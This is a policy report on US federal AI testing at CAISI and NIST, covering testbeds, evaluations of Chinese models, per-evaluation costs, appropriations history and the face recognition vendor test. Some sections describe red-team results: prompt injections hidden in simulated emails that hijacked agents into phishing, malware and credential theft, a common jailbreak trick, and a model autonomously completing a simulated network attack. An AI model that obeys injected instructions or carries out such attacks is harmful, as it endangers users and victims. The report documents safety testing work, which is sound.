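Genesis may also create a need for more testing. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it combines AI models, large datasets and automated laboratories in fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can help cure or cause disease. The institute thinks the order is a good opportunity to modernize the government's oversight of such research. The department would then have to evaluate its own models, and it would have much the same conflict of interest as AI companies do when they test theirs.

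## What a government AI testbed consists of

The bills to build testbeds specify in detail who would run them but barely describe what they would contain. CAISI's existing work is a better guide. Its testbed consists mostly of rented computers, software and secret test questions, plus agreements with companies and agencies that have what CAISI lacks, such as unreleased models and weapons scientists.

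### Computers, networks and secure rooms

Testers first need a running copy of the model. They can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers instead of using the service Z.ai offers its customers. This presumably kept the test questions away from Z.ai, though CAISI warned that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

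The largest open models need a lot of hardware, and CAISI seems to be short of it. In March 2026, NIST asked whether private companies could host such models for CAISI's tests. Vendors would have to get models running quickly, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it doesn't have to protect a copy of the weights from theft. But the test questions pass through computers that NIST does not control. The same month, NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, a group that makes privacy software, to run evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the test writer's data.

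Testing AI agents, which use tools and take actions, also requires an environment where their actions can do no harm. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) said CAISI had built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Testers put prompt injections in the emails and documents to test for agent hijacking, in which the injected instructions take control of an agent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes an earlier round of tests in which hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all inside a simulation.

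Hacking tests take place on an imitation network, or cyber range. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used one called The Last Ones for a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The range has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

CAISI depends on other agencies for classified rooms, because its own mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory could also provide secure space and skilled staff. It recommends that these centers check the classified cyber benchmark that Trump's June 2026 order created, partly because they don't take money from AI developers.

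A complete testbed would also have access to biological and chemical laboratories. An expert can read a model's instructions for making a compound and still be unsure whether they would work. The surest check is to follow them, using a harmless substitute where the real product is dangerous. CAISI's published biology test measures only whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones.

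### Access, secrecy and the right to publish

CAISI's agreements with frontier developers give it access to models before and after release. The two sides share results confidentially so that the company can improve its safeguards and CAISI can improve its methods. Testers have to try to defeat a model's safeguards, which the companies' terms of service usually forbid, so the companies also waive those terms.

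NIST lists a different kind of agreement for outside groups that write tests or hold useful data, including the evaluation group METR, the research organization RAND, and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements let CAISI use private benchmarks and share its improved versions of them.

The test questions have to stay private because a model trained on them might recall the answers. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The developer's own results suggested that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, which included two private sets, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not select those on which DeepSeek did badly.

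Leaked questions may not explain the whole gap, since DeepSeek also lagged on a public set of hacking challenges. Developers choose which results to advertise and have an incentive to pick flattering ones. An independent tester helps with both leaked questions and selective reporting, but outsiders cannot check whether a private test is any good.

In a list of open research questions, NIST warns that claims about what an AI system can do often don't match what the test measured. For instance, a high score on mathematics problems shows accuracy on those problems, but not necessarily a general ability to reason mathematically.

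Tests on dangerous subjects need experts to write the questions and judge the answers. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale built with CAISI, has 600 questions that specialists selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions concern work that could serve good or bad purposes, such as designing a molecule. According to FedScoop, the approximately 30 frontier models Scale tested generally got half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67 percent. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

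A testbed also needs permission to publish, which CAISI seems to have lost. Two assessments of Chinese models came out in July 2026 despite the June ban, but by November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The center had no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

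CAISI still publishes on methods. In late November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "Uplift" is how much a model adds to what a person can already do. The draft may help other testers, but no one will learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

NIST's other AI testbed, launched in July 2026, has simpler rules. Outside groups supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs every model on the same data and publishes the scores on a leaderboard that names each model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually (NIST, 2026), but the programme started with three tests and results from one model.

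### One evaluation from access to report

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to assess it after Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. For an unreleased American model, CAISI would first request access under an agreement.

The testers then need a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, what they already have and what they want to do. One of CAISI's tests fits an attacker who has learned of a flaw in the Chrome browser and wants to turn it into a working attack. Another fits a criminal who sends an email to trick someone else's AI agent.

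Each threat model needs its own tasks. For the browser attack, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI also used 285 hacking challenges, 489 software repair problems, a private test of translating code between programming languages, and several sets of science and mathematics questions.

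Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. It matters because a poor score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. CAISI took several steps to avoid this:

- It used the developer's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning.
- It reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to rule out errors in its setup.
- It used a special prompt from Z.ai for mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.
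- It tested the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off.

CAISI did not remove the tendency to refuse that developers train into models. It also capped tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and ran the models as agents with a fairly basic program. It acknowledges that its scores on the software repair test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices. CAISI's scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum, since a determined attacker with more money might get better results.

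A computer can score most of these tasks. ExploitBench has 16 markers of progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the share of markers the model reaches. CAISI uses other AI models to grade refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of a sample of 10 ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose.

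The scores mean little without a baseline. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the markers on ExploitBench, against 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from the design of school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

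p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

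GLM-5.2's overall ability resembled that of an American model from December 2025, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. Because a single figure can obscure such differences, CAISI calculates a separate one for cyber tasks, which is more useful for judging the danger.

A developer whose model is tested under an agreement would see the results in confidence. There is no sign that Z.ai reviewed the report on GLM-5.2, in which CAISI printed the company's claims beside its own findings. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

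The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so the public probably had to wait at least a month after the model's release to read it.

### TRAINS and the classified nuclear tests

CAISI gets much of its outside expertise through the taskforce it set up in November 2024, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

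- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests together, try to break models and assess risks in fields from pathogens to conventional weapons. CAISI coordinates the work and passes the findings to security agencies that can use them. This makes sense for a small office, which would need years to hire its own nuclear physicists and virologists and get them clearances.

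The nuclear work shows what such experts can add. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting to see whether they would reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

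The classifier lets Anthropic use government scientists' knowledge of which questions should cause alarm without learning the weapons secrets behind it. But the public has little beyond the company's accuracy figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classified results show that Claude was harmless or that it needed urgent fixes.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. It can download most of them, it owes their developers no confidentiality, and Trump's AI Action Plan told it to study them. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025. With that one, it has published at least five evaluations of Chinese developers' models:

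| Published | Model | Tests | Main result | A limit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Hijacking tests took place in a simulation |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | Censorship scores not comparable with September's |
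| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the US frontier | Hacking score estimated from part of the test |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguard tests | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | Attacks on safeguards used prompts alone |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 exploit tasks and a simulated network attack | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Overall cyber score based on one benchmark |

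The most worrying result is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network by itself in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a route for attackers to find. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

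The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release and a few days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. That was early enough to warn people, whereas a thorough report might have come too late. Publishing that early meant narrower testing, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests.

Small differences between scores deserve some caution. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in the assessment of that model and 24 percent in the assessment of Kimi K3 later that month, perhaps because the testers changed the setup. CAISI's summaries can also be slightly imprecise. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks. The two models tied at 40 percent on one cyber benchmark, but Kimi led by 50.5 to 36.7 on the other.

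A bigger worry is that a government has an interest in making its rival's products look bad. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The evaluation did have serious findings, including that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The evaluation also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable to study but doesn't test whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

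CAISI's price comparisons suggest that its staff were not simply writing what Lutnick wanted. In September 2025 they reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less money. But in May 2026 they reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### What it costs to test one model

CAISI does not seem to have published the cost of an evaluation, but its reports contain enough detail for a rough estimate. The estimate below is for unclassified tests of an expensive American model for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its staff and price figures are assumptions.

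| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Ten people for four weeks, each costing $300,000 a year with overheads | $231,000 |
| Computing | 2.23 billion weighted tokens at $25 per million | $56,000 |
| Outside experts | 200 hours of grading at $200 an hour | $40,000 |
| New test questions | Five people for six months, with the cost spread over ten models | $75,000 |
| Total | | $402,000 |

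CAISI measures computing in "weighted" tokens, counting text the model writes in full and text it reads at a much lower rate, roughly in line with companies' prices. It allows one million weighted tokens per hacking challenge and half a million per software repair problem. If the model uses its whole allowance, the hacking set takes 285 million and the software repair set about 245 million.

The other quantities are guesses: 50 million weighted tokens for the private programming test, two million for each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and 50 million for all the short questions. They bring the total to about 712 million, or 2.13 billion if the testers run everything three times. Ten attempts at the cyber range would add 100 million, assuming the limit of 100 million ordinary tokens per attempt equals ten million weighted ones. The estimate leaves out running older models for comparison, since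 CAISI can reuse their scores.

Staff and experts would therefore cost several times as much as computing. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, computing would cost only about $8,000, but the total would still be over $350,000. Four weeks is also a guess, though a reasonable one given the published cases. A one-week test like Kimi K3's would cut the staff cost to about $58,000.

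The estimate seems high for a typical test. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which would have cost $16 million at this rate. Its whole budget is about $10 million a year and it does plenty of other work, so many of those evaluations were probably smaller.

Some tests would cost much more. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would alone cost $200,000. Classified tests would need cleared staff and secure computers, and too little information is public to estimate their cost.

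### Britain's larger institute

ABC News puts the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at around $80 million, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Lekas, the software trade group's representative, cited a roughly similar tenfold gap in staff and funding when he endorsed the 2026 Senate bill.

At $402,000 each, the extra $70 million would pay for about 174 more evaluations a year. Britain doesn't need that many, and a larger institute can spend the money on slower work, such as inventing better tests and building tools that others can use. CAISI already benefits from this work, since it ran the agent tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment on Inspect, the British institute's software.

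In July 2026 the British institute released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators. The same month, an international network of ten members, including Britain and the United States, completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States can use all of this at little cost, but it has to pay for at least one part of a testbed itself, because British staff cannot test American models against American nuclear secrets.

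## What Congress has paid for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

The office had no budget in fiscal 2023, because that year ended a month before the Commerce Department announced the office's creation. Congress provided about $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. In between, the office was renamed, and Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen assignments. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million, and House appropriators proposed up to $15 million.

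### A ceiling inside a larger account

Congress pays for nearly all of NIST's laboratory work, from quantum physics to fire safety, through one account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. The account received $1.25 billion in fiscal 2026. Most of the instructions for dividing the money are in an explanatory statement that accompanies the spending law.

For 2026, Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore have spent nothing on CAISI and still followed the instructions, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI research and measurement.

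Agencies usually follow an explanatory statement even though it is not law, because the committees that write it also decide the next year's budget. A Commerce Secretary who underfunded CAISI would risk criticism at a congressional hearing, but probably not a lawsuit.

One advantage of the shared account for CAISI is that NIST can support it with other AI money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* put the center's existing budget at $11 million, slightly above the ceiling. Inflation adjustments would explain only about $200,000 of the difference. The rest may be rounding or money from NIST's other AI work.

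The House proposals of June 2026 would authorize $20 million or $100 million a year, but even if one became law, appropriators could keep the ceiling by writing "up to $10 million" in the next explanatory statement.

### Level funding in 2024 and 2025

The $10 million figure for 2024 is the one Frank Lucas cited at the September 2024 markup.

Congress funded NIST for fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution rather than an ordinary spending bill. The resolution mostly extended the previous year's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by the agency's budget and policy directors, puts funding for NIST's own research at $857.2 million in both years.

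An established laboratory can operate on a repeat of last year's budget, although inflation makes it a small cut. This is harder for a new office, because its first budget is usually small and its plans depend on growth. Continuing resolutions also generally forbid new programmes and lack the committees' usual detailed instructions. The AI Safety Institute already existed, so it could continue, but it got no increase and no new instruction protecting its share. Commerce Department officials had more freedom than usual to decide what it received, in the same year that DOGE was looking for cuts.

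Money was not NIST's only constraint. Its budget submission shows that it had $51 million for AI in 2025 and committed only $38.2 million, leaving a quarter unused. It then planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than Congress appropriated for AI that year, so it apparently carried most of the leftover money forward. The change of administration and the government's hiring restrictions probably explain some of the delay.

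### The fiscal 2026 law

The administration's first budget proposed a deep cut to NIST. NIST (2025) put the request at $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million, while MeriTalk reported a cut of $325 million from the 2025 level. The two figures are consistent if NIST was comparing the request with its 2024 budget, which included $303 million in earmarks. Earmarks are funds for particular projects that members of Congress request, usually for their own states or districts. AIP's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) leaves them out of most of its charts because they distort comparisons so much.

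Neither chamber's appropriators accepted the cut. In July 2025, the Senate committee voted 19 to 10 for a bill with $1.6 billion for NIST (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). That September, the House committee approved $1.28 billion by 34 to 28 (Friedman, 2025, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*). The final law, which Trump signed in January 2026, provided $1.847 billion, more than either committee had proposed.

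Under the fiscal year 2026 agreement, funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million from 2025. The agency's total funding grew because Congress added $663.2 million in earmarks and $40.2 million for repairs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, presents the agreement as a rejection of Trump's "steep proposed cuts to scientific research", which is true compared with his request.

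Appropriators evidently found money for projects they cared about. The earmarks in NIST's budget alone totaled 66 times the maximum it was supposed to spend on CAISI. In *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*, Maryland's two senators announced $58.7 million for 39 local projects in the same spending bill.

NIST's AI budget rose from $51 million to $56 million despite the cut to the agency's research. NIST spread the reduction over fields that were not administration priorities.

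### What the center said to need, and what the White House requested

At the House Science hearing on 14 January 2026, Obernolte estimated that CAISI needed close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but he did not commit to a figure.

The administration's 2027 request for CAISI was about a quarter of Obernolte's estimate, but it included an extra $16 million, the only programme increase in the NIST request. The administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget by more than half, to $853.9 million, mainly by dropping earmarks and a programme that helps small manufacturers. It also proposed cutting quantum science by $29.5 million and basic measurement by $52.9 million.

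About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, and is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". In June, Gates and Szakal put the proposed total at $28 million instead of $27 million, apparently because they counted an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of CAISI's increase.

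That April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) had asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recognized "the importance of voluntary standards, testing, and evaluation" but provided only up to $15 million, a little over half of what the president had requested. It approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

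The table leaves earmarks out of the percentages, since NIST passes that money on to outside projects.

| | 2024 law | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | $1,460 million | $1,157 million | $1,847 million | $854 million | $1,300 million |
| NIST, without earmarks | $1,157 million | $1,157 million | $1,184 million | $854 million | $1,025 million |
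| NIST's own research | $857 million | $857 million | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million |
| The center | $10 million | No new figure | Up to $10 million | $27 million | Up to $15 million |
| Center's share, without earmarks | 0.9% | | At most 0.8% | 3.2% | At most 1.5% |

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its text much later, on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no separate figure for CAISI. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is labeled a draft for use in preparing for a markup.

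NIST is operating under another continuing resolution. The House cleared it on 1 September, and it runs through 11 December, according to Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. If NIST kept CAISI to the 2026 ceiling, CAISI would receive about $2 million for the 72 days the resolution covers. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that negotiations were still under way in November and funding levels were unsettled. Congress has to agree on a budget within days or extend the resolution again, which would further delay any expansion.

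### Staff and pay

NIST's research account funded 2,675 positions in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8 percent. AI was the only field in the account to grow. Its positions, which include those at CAISI, rose from 81 to 93.

Some of the lost positions were probably empty already. In 2025 the 2,675 positions produced only 2,218 full-time years of work, and the 81 AI positions produced 67. A larger budget would not have helped much if NIST could not fill its existing positions.

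The 2027 request would add 34 positions for CAISI, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offense. NIST expected delays in hiring, so it budgeted for the equivalent of only 25 full-time employees in the first year. About $5.1 million of the $16 million would go to salaries and benefits, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other services.

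NIST budgeted $169,279 a year for each of the most senior jobs, but AI companies also want to hire the people who could fill them. The House codification bill's special pay for up to 15 experts would help NIST recruit them.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews (2026), which cited Reuters. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The move might give the officials more influence, but it would leave a very small office with fewer experienced people to run tests. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington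 is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argues that the government needs to start rebuilding its AI expertise now.

### Buildings and new duties

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also has expensive buildings to maintain. Congress provided $128 million for NIST's facilities in 2026, of which about $57 million was for recurring costs. NIST planned to spend the rest on projects such as structural repairs, new roofs, the central utility plant at its Maryland campus and two chillers in Colorado. The increase in facilities funding alone was four times CAISI's funding ceiling.

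For 2027 the administration proposed returning to $87.8 million, and the House committee agreed. NIST's plan for that sum includes $5.5 million each for emergency repairs and elevators, and $4 million for work such as roof repairs and waterproofing a radiation laboratory. An agency that needs these repairs has little spare money for a new office, and appropriators who want to help NIST have many repairs to fund. A leaking roof would not necessarily interrupt CAISI's tests, which run mostly on rented computers.

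The House committee also gave CAISI and NIST more to do. CAISI's $15 million would have to cover a grant programme for making AI chips more secure and verifying their location, presumably to catch smuggling. The committee did not say how much should go to grants. If the grants took $5 million, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2026.

NIST would also have 180 days to write a security framework for AI systems and publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. It would have to find or develop AI resources for small businesses too. The committee provided no dedicated funding for these tasks, though it provided up to $8 million to train first responders to use drones.

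### Dollars per published evaluation

NIST attached a target to its request for more money. CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029, the numbers would be 12 and five.

Dividing CAISI's budget by these targets gives a rough cost per published evaluation:

| | CAISI's budget | Published evaluations in 2027 | Cost per evaluation |
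|---|---|---|---|
| Without the increase | $11 million | 4 | $2.75 million |
| With the increase | $27 million | 8 | $3.4 million |
| The increase alone | $16 million | 4 | $4 million |

These costs are far higher than the estimate of $402,000 for testing one expensive model, mainly because CAISI's budget also pays for its other duties and for the many evaluations it doesn't publish. The extra money would also look like better value after the first year. If the increase stayed at $16 million, it would pay for seven more published evaluations in 2029, at about $2.3 million each.

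The target is a poor measure of whether CAISI is doing its job, because it would count a report on a harmless model but not a secret warning that leads a company to fix a dangerous one. The target is also awkward for the administration, under which CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. CAISI published at least four evaluations of Chinese models in fiscal 2026, so it was already meeting the lower target, but it would miss even that one if the halt lasted through 2027.

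### Did Congress support testing mainly in words?

Members of both parties have praised the office since 2024, but its funding has not kept up. Ten million dollars was worth less in 2026 than in 2024, and the office had more models to test and more assignments. The House appropriators' offer for 2027 is particularly hard to defend as strong support, because it would have given CAISI $12 million less than the president wanted while providing $274.6 million for earmarks in the same account.

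CAISI's own budget line arguably understates what the government spends on AI testing. NIST had $56 million for AI in 2026, and some of its measurement research presumably helps CAISI design better tests. Other agencies lend experts, and the Energy Department pays for its own share of the joint tests. NIST also received $4.3 million from the General Services Administration in 2025 to modernize its computer systems, though it is unclear whether any of that reached CAISI.

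I would not stretch this reply too far.

Most of NIST's AI money pays for research and standards, and other agencies can withdraw their experts when they have more urgent work. Neither that money nor those experts can replace a budget that CAISI's director can plan around.

The unspent money from 2025 is a better defense of the appropriators. The AI programme left a quarter of its funds uncommitted that year, so it could not have used $100 million well the next year unless it spent most of it on contractors and computers. That supports raising the budget in steps, as the administration's request would have done, and making it easier to hire. It doesn't explain why the figure stayed at $10 million for so long, or why Congress made it a ceiling.

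## NIST's earlier voluntary tests of commercial technology

NIST was testing companies' software by agreement long before it had an AI safety office. Its best-known programme tests face recognition. No law requires developers to take part, but more than 100 have, and NIST publishes the results under their names.

The same approach will probably work for some kinds of CAISI tests of frontier models. It is much less suited to tests of dangerous abilities, mainly because face recognition companies want high scores and publicity, while AI companies don't want their models known for giving the best advice on nerve gas.

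### How the face recognition tests work

Face recognition software does two main jobs. In one-to-one verification, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In one-to-many identification, it searches for a person in a database of photographs, called a gallery.

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, according to Romine, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, the testimony that the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory gave to Congress in January 2020. A test works roughly as follows:

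1. The developer signs an agreement and accepts that NIST will publish its results by name. Any organization in the world can take part, free of charge.
2. The developer sends NIST a compiled piece of software that fits a standard interface. NIST can run it without seeing how it works.
3. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs from government databases, such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. The developer never sees the photographs, and the software may not learn from them during the test.
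4. NIST calculates the error rates and posts them on its website.

A developer can submit new software every four months.

The 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* allows a developer to withdraw without any public record only before NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results. If developers could see their scores before deciding whether to withdraw, those with weak scores would leave, and the published results would make the industry look better than it is.

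NIST sets no pass mark and does not endorse any product, but developers must meet a minimum one-to-one accuracy to enter the harder one-to-many test. NIST set a new minimum in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

### The two error rates

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software matches. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match.

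Suppose NIST runs an algorithm on 1,000,000 pairs of different people and 100,000 pairs of the same person. The algorithm wrongly matches 10 of the first set and misses 500 of the second:

- False match rate = 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.001%
- False non-match rate = 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%

A higher threshold might reduce the false matches to 1 but increase the misses to 1,000. A bank worried about impostors might prefer that, but someone unlocking a phone might not. A company that advertises only one of the two rates tells buyers very little, because it can make either rate look excellent by moving the threshold.

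Searching a gallery is harder because every photograph in it is another chance to go wrong. If each comparison has a false match rate of f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

At the rate above, a search for someone who isn't in a gallery of 10,000 people would produce a false match about 9.5 percent of the time. In a gallery of a million, a false match would be almost certain. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and real errors are not fully so, but it shows why software that works well on a phone could be useless for searching a national database.

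### The 2019 study of demographic differences

The programme's most influential study is probably *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people to find out whether error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

NIST kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, because nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead set false match rates equal across groups and compared false non-match rates, which hid the largest differences because those turned out to be in false matches.

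False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. False non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

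Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low false match rates on East Asian faces. Romine suggested that training data might partly explain this, though NIST had not studied the causes. Some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives, so a buyer concerned about the problem could choose a better product.

This is about as good as voluntary testing gets. Developers volunteered their software, and NIST published more than 1,200 pages of charts covering every algorithm, even though the results were embarrassing for most of the developers.

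In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the differences remained after the study. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In a better example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

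The figure of 200 may partly reflect the makeup of NIST's gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. The software therefore had about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse two East Asian women as two Eastern European women. If false positives rise in proportion to those chances, the gallery explains a factor of 3.4 and the algorithm is responsible for the remaining factor of about 60, which is still very bad.

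### Scale and leading results

The programme has grown since 2013, when 16 organizations took part. In 2018, NIST tested 127 one-to-many algorithms from 40 developers, and the best failed in about 0.25 percent of mugshot searches. By February 2023, the French company Idemia had correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a mugshot test involving 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NIST had by then evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers. Newcomers since then include Iris ID and Vietnam's FPT Telecom, which debuted in the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

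The leading developers are now close together on the older one-to-one tests, so they compete more on difficult photographs and demographic differences, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*. But newcomers can still do well. TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings in September 2026, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

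### Why companies take part

Developers get free testing on millions of photographs that they could not legally or cheaply collect themselves. They can also use the tests for publicity, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in an August press release about its top results in the one-to-many test. The agreement allows such advertising if the company states that NIST does not endorse the product.

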